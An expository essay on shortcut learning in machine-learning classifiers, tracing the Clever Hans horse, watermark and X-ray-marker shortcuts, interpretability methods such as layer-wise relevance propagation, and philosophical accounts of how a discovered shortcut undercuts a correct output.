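# Shortcut learning and the evidential weight of a model's correct predictions

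## Shortcuts, correct predictions and ways of looking inside a model

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic in 1904. In machine learning, the "Clever Hans effect" occurs when a model gives right answers for an incidental reason, as when an image-recognition program identifies cows by the grass they stand on. Another common term is shortcut learning. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that research communities study the same problem under several other names and seldom cite one another. People often discover the problem in a model that had been performing well. They then have to reconcile its long run of correct outputs with the fact that it produced them by a method nobody would have accepted.

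### What Hans did, and what Pfungst found

The horse, Hans, belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When a visitor asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine times and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, and spelled words using a table that turned letters into pairs of numbers. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a circus trick seem unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

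Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with experiments he described in *Clever Hans* (1911). He tested the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when no one had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans tapped the right total in 3 of 31 trials. When the men told each other their numbers and repeated the problems, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

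To find out what Hans was picking up from the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% when he could. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly from relief of tension, and Hans stopped. The questioners had no idea they were doing this, and some refused to believe it afterwards. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

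Von Osten had known all along that Hans did badly with people who did not know the answer, which was the condition that eventually exposed the horse. He thought Hans sensed their ignorance and lost respect for them, so he did not treat the failures as evidence against the horse's abilities.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. Yet nearly all of the horse's answers to informed questioners were correct, because the questioner knew the right number and so the head movement came at the right moment. A child in the courtyard who had never learned fractions could have found out the sum of two fifths and a half by counting the taps, but could not have relied on Hans for a sum that nobody there had worked out.

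### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news article, to one of a fixed list of categories. In machine learning, developers don't write the rule for this by hand. They collect examples, label each with the right category, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. In a neural network, the adjustable parts are numbers called weights, which set how strongly each simple unit, or neuron, influences the neurons in the next layer. Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, a formula called the loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody specifies which property of a picture makes it a picture of a cow, and relying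 on any property that goes with the label will reduce the error.

Developers check a classifier by scoring it on labelled data held back from training, usually chosen at random. The held-back examples are called the test set, and the examples used for learning are called the training set. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set. But a random split won't reveal that a model relies on a cue running through the whole collection, because the cue will appear in both sets.

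Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work well on new pictures laid out the same way, so a high score on those pictures is not enough to determine which rule the network has learned. When they moved the stars and moons around, the network's performance fell to chance because it had learned to use position.

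Collecting more data from the same source cannot separate two rules that agree on everything the source produces. Real cues usually have exceptions, but a few may make little difference. Suppose that 99 pictures in 100 respect the layout. A rule based only on position then scores 99%, while a rule based on shape that misjudges two pictures in 100 scores 98%. Developers who choose between models by their scores on such data will pick the shortcut. Delzer and Bender note more generally that validation data, the part set aside for these choices, often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data.

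Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of news articles for training fake-news detectors. All the real articles came from one news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma deleted the name, along with topic labels that gave the answer away and thousands of duplicate articles. The detector's F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1 that falls when a classifier misses fake articles or flags real ones) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Small traces of the agency's house style remained throughout the text, and removing the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left a score of 0.926.

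Verma then trained detectors on some topics and tested them on others. DistilBERT, a larger language model, had scored 0.9995 on data from its training topics, but on new topics its ability to rank fake above real fell about two and a half times as much as that of the simple word-counting model. On a separately built collection of political claims, every detector ranked true and false items at close to chance. This last test was a little unfair because the collection consists of short statements and the detectors had learned from full articles, so the drop across topics is stronger evidence against them.

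### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. The definition depends on a distinction between two kinds of test. In an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test, the examples come from the same source as the training examples and are collected in the same way. In an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, they differ from the training examples in some systematic way. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, while the intended rule passes both. Pfungst in effect ran an o.o.d. test when he used questioners who did not know the answer, since a person who knew it had been present at every ordinary exhibition.

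A more formal version appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the target (the fact that the model is meant to detect) over and above what the core part carries. In the data on which people later use the model, it carries none. With y for the target:

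- in training, z_spurious and y are dependent, given z_core;
- in use, z_spurious and y are independent, given z_core.

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on z_spurious. Under this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on the setting. The upward jerk of the questioner's head was all Hans needed to answer correctly in one courtyard, but it would have been useless in another.

A shortcut's outputs can be true under either definition. Within the original source they mostly are, which is how the rule got through testing. But a shortcut does undermine claims about a model's ability. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology that warns against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. In their version, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its performance adequately.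 That is sound advice about what a model can do, but it doesn't settle how to judge a particular output that came from the shortcut and may well be right.

### Two ways of looking inside

An out-of-distribution test can show that a model relied on the wrong feature, but it often can't show which feature. To find out, researchers use methods that work back from a single output.

Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts of the input. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) states the rule that each neuron divides its relevance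 among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 8 for "horse", and two neurons in the layer below contributed 6 and 2 of it. They receive relevance scores of 6 and 2. A third of the first neuron's activity came from a pixel on the animal's flank and two thirds from a pixel in a caption, so it passes back 2 and 4. All of the second neuron's activity came from the caption pixel, so it passes back 2. The flank pixel ends with 2 and the caption pixel with 6, which still add up to 8. A real network repeats this division through many layers, and the result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture.

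*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that needs no access to the network's insides. LIME makes many copies of one input, each with some words or image patches missing, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Among the words that mattered most for one message were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. It is disputed whether scores of this kind always identify what drove the output, but here the word counts make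 the explanation easy to believe.

Circuit analysis examines the steps between a model's input and its output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A circuit is the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, and the basic tool for finding it is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an input that produces the behaviour and on an altered input that does not, then copies one internal state from the first run into the second. If the behaviour returns, that state plays a causal part in it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a related kind of swap inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*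 describes, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researchers' tracing suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas", then combined it with "say a capital" to reach "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

One successful swap is evidence about one prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for more before making a firm claim about a circuit, namely evidence that restoring the state brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, substituting a simpler circuit preserves the behaviour, and all of this holds on fresh examples. Pfungst had met much of that standard with external tests on the horse, first hiding the questioner's head movement and then producing it at will.

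Using tools like these, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier with excellent test scores had been recognising many horse pictures by a source tag in the corner. The pictures did contain horses, so the classifier's predictions were correct. Does it matter that they were correct because of the tag?

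## Classifiers found to rely on watermarks, scanner markings and recording artefacts

### The tag on the horse pictures

The source tag explains only some of the horse classifier's correct predictions. The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of thing, including boats, sheep and horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a deep (many-layered) neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that compares small patches of a picture with 256 typical patterns and adds up the results using learned weights. The neural network had already been trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection.

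The older Fisher vector classifier and the network were about equally good at recognising horses. Their scores for average precision, the usual measure for this collection, were 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. A program scores 100% if it ranks every test picture with a horse ahead of every picture without one. The gap was much wider when averaged over all 20 categories, at 59.99% against 72.12%, so horses looked like one of the Fisher vector classifier's strengths.

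Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had first noticed that the two programs reached these scores in different ways, using heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. For a horse picture, the relevance in the network's heatmap fell on the animal, while almost all of it in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap fell on a small copyright tag in the bottom left-hand corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that software had gathered the collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

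Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had got right, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. The same edit hardly changed the network's output. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car in a green meadow. When the researchers pasted the tag onto that picture, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

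These edits show that the tag could determine the classifier's answer, but a few pictures can't show how often it did. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a whole category into groups. It shrinks each heatmap to a coarse grid, links it to the few others it most resembles, and then finds clusters with many links inside them and few between them. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures formed four clusters. In one, the relevance fell on a horse and rider, and in another it fell on wooden hurdles and other features of a riding competition. In the remaining two it fell on the tag, which sits in different places in upright and wide pictures.

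So the classifier used several cues to identify horse pictures, and some of them came from the horses themselves. The scores also suggest this. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and a program that used only the tag would have had to rank those by guesswork, so its average precision would have been far below 80%. In the study's appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the test pictures by whether they had the tag. The classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

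*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* concludes that predictors of this kind will certainly fail in the real world, where horses have no copyright tag. That seems too strong for this classifier. It would lose the help of the tag, and probably of the hurdles, but it had already found many horses in images without a tag. None of these studies tested it on a new set of ordinary horse photographs, which would have settled the question.

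The neural network also had a shortcut, though for aeroplanes rather than horses. It needed square inputs, so the developers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use that. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only when SpRAy grouped the aeroplane heatmaps. A model that passes inspection on one category may still have a shortcut for another, and inspection by eye may not find it.

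### Markings and posture in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so these teams typically took their positive examples from one source and their negative examples from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

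DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned. They built their first dataset in the usual way. It had 408 positive X-rays, which volunteers had collected from journal figures and websites in a GitHub repository, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second dataset, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on held-back X-rays from the same dataset (the internal test) and on X-rays from the other (the external test).

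The scores were areas under the curve (AUCs). An AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeGrave and colleagues obtained internal AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 for the two training datasets, and external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. Performance fell even with the Spanish data, where both halves came from one region. The margin above chance roughly halved, from 0.49 to between 0.20 and 0.26. An article from the researchers' own department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, described this as accuracy falling by half, but halving the AUC itself would have reduced it to about chance.

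DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this fall. Simpler models did no better on the external test. Performance also did not improve when X-rays were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, which ruled out the explanation that the external positives were merely harder to see.

The researchers then used attribution heatmaps to look for the cues. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. In a second method, a pair of networks learned to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. The redrawn pictures had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often had altered markers and borders too, so the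 X-rays contained both signs of the disease and incidental differences that a model could learn.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative X-ray, the swap raised the network's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. On the positive X-ray, swapping the markers lowered the odds in favour of COVID-19 from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. No random patch lowered them as much, but the network still correctly favoured COVID-19 by a wide margin, so its prediction also depended on something other than the marker.

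The network was also sensitive to posture. The shoulders tended to be at the very top of the picture in positive X-rays and a little lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, the network's estimate of the chance that the X-ray was positive rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, which was not enough to change its answer.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the external score overstates how well the networks detected COVID-19, because both datasets may contain the same shortcut. They showed that networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to score above chance in both without detecting any disease. They also found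 the difference in posture in both of their datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the performance. This is a reasonable inference because about half of the margin disappeared on the external data and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts, but they did not measure how much.

According to the Allen School article, at least one of the published systems, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors there used it on patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because hospitals had laboratory tests for COVID-19.

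### Cues that run through the whole X-ray

Developers can crop out a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but hospitals' machines and software also produce images with different contrast and sharpness, which affects every pixel. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, 2023) found a way to check whether a dataset contains such a cue before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

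Researchers took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two groups, and changed the contrast of one group. Because neither group showed disease, networks trained to separate them could only be learning contrast. The researchers trained a second set of networks to detect sharpness in the same way. They then tested each network on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected positive and negative cases from the same hospitals over the same period. To pass, a network had to do no better than chance at separating positive from negative cases in the original X-rays, but separate them almost perfectly once the researchers had changed the contrast or sharpness of one group.

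On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, both scored close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data. On internal tests, the COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 and the Henry Ford model 0.78. On three outside datasets, the COVIDx model fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, while the Henry Ford model stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. Anyone choosing by internal score would have picked the model that was nearly useless on outside data. The detectives show only that the cue was available in COVIDx, not that the diagnostic model used it, but the model's drop on outside data makes that likely. The Henry Ford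 model's steady performance is encouraging, although it could still depend partly on a cue that all four datasets share.

A model can score poorly on external data without having learned a shortcut. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published model designs on X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on a Spanish dataset. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung conditions. In the Spanish dataset, 76 of the 426 positive X-rays showed no visible sign of COVID-19 and another 100 showed only mild signs. Even a model that relied only on diseased lung tissue would have had trouble with many of those. Experiments that change only the cue, such as the marker swap, are therefore better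 evidence of a shortcut than a fall in the score.

### Skin photographs

Dermatology has the same problem with rulers and ink markings. If doctors are more likely to lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole or circle it in ink, the ruler or ink will predict the diagnosis. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) analysed similar artefacts in ISIC 2019, a large collection of skin-lesion pictures, as well as in ImageNet and a collection of faces. They extended SpRAy to measure how far an artefact affected each category, then reduced the models' dependence on it, either by correcting for it during further training or by adding layers to a finished network to stop the unwanted feature from reaching the output. The second method leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which makes it easier to tell what the shortcut was contributing.

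### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers are now built on a foundation model, which has learned general descriptions of pictures from a very large collection that nobody labelled for a particular task. Developers train a small classifier on those descriptions. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether these classifiers inherit shortcuts from the foundation model.

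They first built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative X-rays, was 88.6%. As in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, all the positives came from the GitHub repository, but here so did some of the negatives. The classifier was right about every X-ray from the American hospital archive, all of which were negative. On the GitHub X-rays its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in about ten of the 25 negatives in the test (40%).

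To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an existing extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. It scores pairs of patches, one from each picture. For two COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came largely from writing that appeared on both. PubMedCLIP correctly grouped the two, but the writing did not distinguish positive from negative X-rays within the GitHub collection.

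The general-purpose model CLIP had the same weakness. A classifier built on it sorted pictures of trucks into eight types with 85.0% accuracy, but the similarity it found between two garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost almost no accuracy in the same test, so the logo was not just covering up something important. The researchers then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with logos, so the classifier had been using text it did not need.

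For pictures of people holding fish, the representations produced by SimCLR and Barlow Twins reflected the people far more than the fish. When the test included only pictures with people in them, SimCLR's accuracy at naming 16 kinds of fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute all three models' shortcuts to the training method more than to the data. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and any writing in the picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that.

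The last test used a simple factory inspection program that compared each picture of a product with pictures of sound products and reported a defect if the difference was large. It had an F1 score of 0.92, and its heatmaps fell mostly on the defects, but they also showed that fine-grained variation all over the picture contributed to its output. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such variation, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the inputs slightly from the start solved the problem, giving F1 scores of 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

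*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found such effects in every model it examined, at least in some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues' later claim to be the first to show them in unsupervised learning is therefore not quite right for factory inspection and similar tasks.

### Speech recordings without the speech

Some researchers hope to diagnose illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and depression from a person's voice. A simple check on these systems is to remove the voice from the recordings. Liu and colleagues (2024) used only the silent parts of the Pitt corpus, a standard set of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and classified the speakers with nearly 100% accuracy. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports this result and tries the same check on five other datasets.

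The researchers used software to detect speech, cut it out, and joined the remaining audio. They then trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on the parts without speech. The results below are F1 scores, weighted by category size, for one of the three sets of sound features they tried. The stuttering dataset has no healthy speakers, so the task for that dataset was to identify where the recording took place.

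| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Parts without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a disorder of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma's results give only mixed support to their conclusion that silence often does as well as speech. On MDVR-KCL, removing the speech sharply lowered the scores with all three sets of features, as expected if the classifier needs the voice. In the depression dataset, 209 of the 275 people were not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66 on a test group with the same mix. With one set of features, the classifiers scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence, which may only mean that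 neither classifier had learned much.

TORGO gives the most striking result of the four medical datasets, but it has only 15 speakers, so a test group of one fifth has three people. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, which remains in a recording after the speech is removed, so some of what the classifier used might have been a real symptom. The clearest result is for the recording site. If a classifier can tell from silence where a recording was made, any dataset with patients recorded in one place and healthy people in another will contain a shortcut.

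Jouaiti and Ma also tried to remove a suspected cue. Attribution scores for TORGO pointed to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice. After they evened out the loudness, the classifier still scored 0.83 on full recordings and 0.92 on silence, using other features. They acknowledge that they have neither shown that all the performance comes from such cues nor identified exactly what the cues are.

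### Partial reliance, and cues inside the object

In most of these cases, the cue came from the source of the data. One website supplied the tagged horse pictures, one repository supplied the COVID-19 patients, and a particular room or microphone may have correlated with a diagnosis. The factory program is an exception, because the fine-grained variation in its pictures did not have to correlate with defects. Its method of comparison had a weakness that did no harm until the pictures changed.

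The models depended on their cues to very different degrees. The COVIDx model kept little more than a tenth to a fifth of its margin over chance when tested outside its own dataset, while the truck classifier lost 4.5 percentage points to the logos and regained them when the researchers removed its sensitivity to text. These figures are averages, so they are a poor guide to whether any particular correct answer depended on the cue. The horse classifier, for example, depended on the tag for some pictures and could not have used it for most of the others. A better test is to remove the cue from the picture in question and check whether the model's answer changes. The answer for the COVID-positive X-ray stayed the same when the marker was swapped, although the patient's posture could still have been a cue.

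The location of the cue also matters. Bach and colleagues compared the average relevance of pixels outside an object's bounding box with the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, because the classifier relied on water and sky. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane". Water is part of the background, as the copyright tag was, but there is a much stronger case for counting it as evidence, since boats are usually on water in any collection of photographs.

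A cue can also be part of the object and still be a poor guide to it. The same classifier recognised sheep largely by the texture of their wool, a limited rule more than an accidental one, and took little account of their shape. Its average precision for sheep was 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the network, whose heatmaps followed the animal's outline.

Contrast and sharpness are harder to classify, because they are properties of the lungs as they appear in the X-ray but come from the machine. Jouaiti and Ma mention a study in which covering the lungs made no difference to the accuracy of certain COVID-19 classifiers, which shows that those models were using something other than the lungs. The opposite test, removing everything except the lungs, is less informative. Zhang and colleagues cite a model trained on X-rays cropped to the lung tissue, with every marker gone. It was still almost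 perfect on its own data, but its performance did not carry over to real clinical data.

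## The argument that a shortcut discredits a correct output

### What a correct output might be evidence for

A shortcut spoils some uses of a correct output and leaves others alone. When the Fisher vector classifier labels a picture "horse", people might treat that output as evidence for any of these claims:

- the label claim, that there is a horse in this picture;
- the ability claim, that the classifier can recognise horses;
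- the data claim, that pictures of this kind contain a signal by which a program could recognise horses.

Evidence that an answer is correct need not be evidence that whoever gave it has the relevant ability. A child could learn a sum from the taps of the horse Clever Hans, but the taps were no evidence that Hans could add.

The claim that the data contain information about the label is trivial for horses, since anyone can see them in the photographs. In medicine, testing that claim is often the purpose of the research. Nobody knows in advance whether a recording of someone's voice contains usable signs of depression, and a classifier that scores well seems to show that it does. If the classifier relied on the hum of the room, its score shows only that the recordings of people with and without depression differ in some way.

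In the documented cases, the researchers knew the outputs were correct because they already had the right labels. Someone who has looked at a picture and seen a horse should be just as sure it shows a horse after learning about the copyright tag. Only the ability claim and the data claim are still in question. Doctors, by contrast, run a classifier because they don't know whether the patient is ill, and they care about its abilities only so far as these bear on that question.

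People can easily move from doubting a claim about what a network can do to doubting its individual correct outputs. If a network relied on laterality markers, that would seriously undermine a paper's claim that networks can detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but it would be no reason to doubt the diagnosis of a patient whose laboratory test has come back positive.

### The argument in numbered steps

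Suppose that a classifier has given an output, nobody has checked it, and somebody then discovers the shortcut. The argument for disregarding the output is this:

1. The cue produced this output.
2. The cue is not connected to the target in a way that makes the output track the target.
3. Therefore the output gives little or no support to the claim that the target is present.

Roughly, an output tracks its target if the output would have been different without the target. The classifier's answer of "horse" for the sports car with the pasted tag did not track a horse, because it gave that answer when no horse was present.

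Step 1 is about the inside of the model, and heatmaps can misrepresent it. Step 2 is mostly about the world outside. Someone has to collect pictures with tags and count the horses to learn whether the two go together, because examining the classifier can't show this. People are apt to skip this check because a copyright tag seems a silly way to find a horse, but tags and horses can still be strongly correlated. In the PASCAL collection, a tag in the corner was a good sign of a horse, so step 2 is doubtful for pictures from that collection and far more plausible for pictures from elsewhere.

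The case against the ability claim is shorter because it does not need step 2. If every horse picture in a collection had a tag and no other picture did, a classifier that responded only to tags would be right every time. Its outputs would be excellent evidence of which pictures contained horses, but they would not show that it could recognise a horse. A strong correlation can therefore support the label claim but not the ability claim.

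If a classifier relies on a shortcut, its score is no longer a reason to believe that the data contain the signal, but this doesn't show that the signal is missing. The X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied contained real signs of the disease as well as misleading markers.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

In philosophy, a "defeater" is information that takes away someone's justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence is connected to the conclusion in the usual way. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, illustrate both with a wall that looks red. The painter's statement that the wall is white rebuts the belief that it is red. Learning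 that a red light is shining on the wall undercuts the belief, but is no reason to think that the wall is some other colour, since red walls also look red in red light.

When a model diagnoses a disease, discovering that it relied on a shortcut means that its output no longer supports the diagnosis, but the patient may still have the disease. A negative laboratory test, by contrast, is evidence that the patient does not have it.

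A rebutting defeater can lower someone's confidence below where it started, whereas an undercutting defeater should return it to where it would have been without the evidence. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a wall is red, sees it as red, and then learns that their colour vision does no better than chance. Their confidence should go back to 80%. Similarly, if a doctor judged from a patient's symptoms that there was a 30% chance of COVID-19, a positive output from a classifier that turns out to be no better than chance should leave the doctor at 30%. The doctor has no reason to tell the patient that the result was false. Most shortcuts do better than chance in some settings, and there the remaining support has to be calculated.

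*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) makes a similar point about attempts to discredit moral beliefs by explaining how they evolved. A debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. Likewise, if a network relies on markers, its negative outputs are as doubtful as its positive ones, and a hospital would be mistaken to keep trusting only the negatives.

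### Fuel gauges and people's own beliefs

"You just believe that because..." is a familiar way to attack someone's opinion. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the examples of telling people that they are atheists only because atheists raised them, or that they think death is bad only because natural selection programmed them to. The philosopher Roger White, who used the phrase as the title of a 2010 paper, distinguishes two ways such an explanation might damage a belief's justification. A blocking debunker prevents the belief from ever being justified, whether or not the believer knows about it. An undermining debunker removes existing justification when the believer learns of the debunker.

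Undermining better describes what happened with the horse classifier. Before anyone had seen the heatmaps, people who trusted its outputs had a good test score as evidence, and it would be harsh to say that their trust was never justified. Theories of justification differ on whether a belief is justified when the believer doesn't know that something is wrong with its source. According to Kahane, on any plausible theory, believers cannot simply keep the belief as before once they find out.

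White gives a stuck fuel gauge as an example of an explanation that does undermine a belief. A driver believes that the tank is full because the gauge reads full, then learns that the needle is stuck. The needle would have been in the same position if the tank were empty, so the driver no longer has any reason to believe that the tank is full.

White does not think this carries over to people's beliefs in general. A person who believes that the earth is billions of years old normally reasons from rocks and radioactive decay, or from what geologists have told them, rather than from the fact that they believe it. If they learn that they hold the belief because of where they went to school, they have learned something about how they came to assess the evidence, but the evidence itself may be as good as before.

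A second case shows why this is disputed. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks for the goods to go to Los Angeles instead. The pilot studies the dials, reasons correctly and becomes confident that there is enough fuel. Ground control then calls to say that the pilot has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that makes people's reasoning about such readings no better than chance, although everything seems normal to them. Ground control is mistaken, but the pilot has every reason to trust it. Many philosophers think that the pilot should now abandon the new confidence, but others, including White, have argued against this sort of verdict.

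Before take-off, a sensible pilot would say that certain readings make it likely that there is enough fuel, and that the state of the pilot's brain has no bearing on how much fuel those readings indicate. In the air, the state of the pilot's brain seems to matter a great deal. Standard probability theory has trouble reconciling these two attitudes. It has no such trouble with an instrument, because a sensible person's confidence in a reading depended on the instrument's reliability from the start. The paper concludes that people can treat thermometers, other people's testimony and probably their own eyesight as instruments in this sense. They cannot treat their judgements about what the evidence supports in the same way, at least if the pilot's doubt is about what it is rational to conclude.

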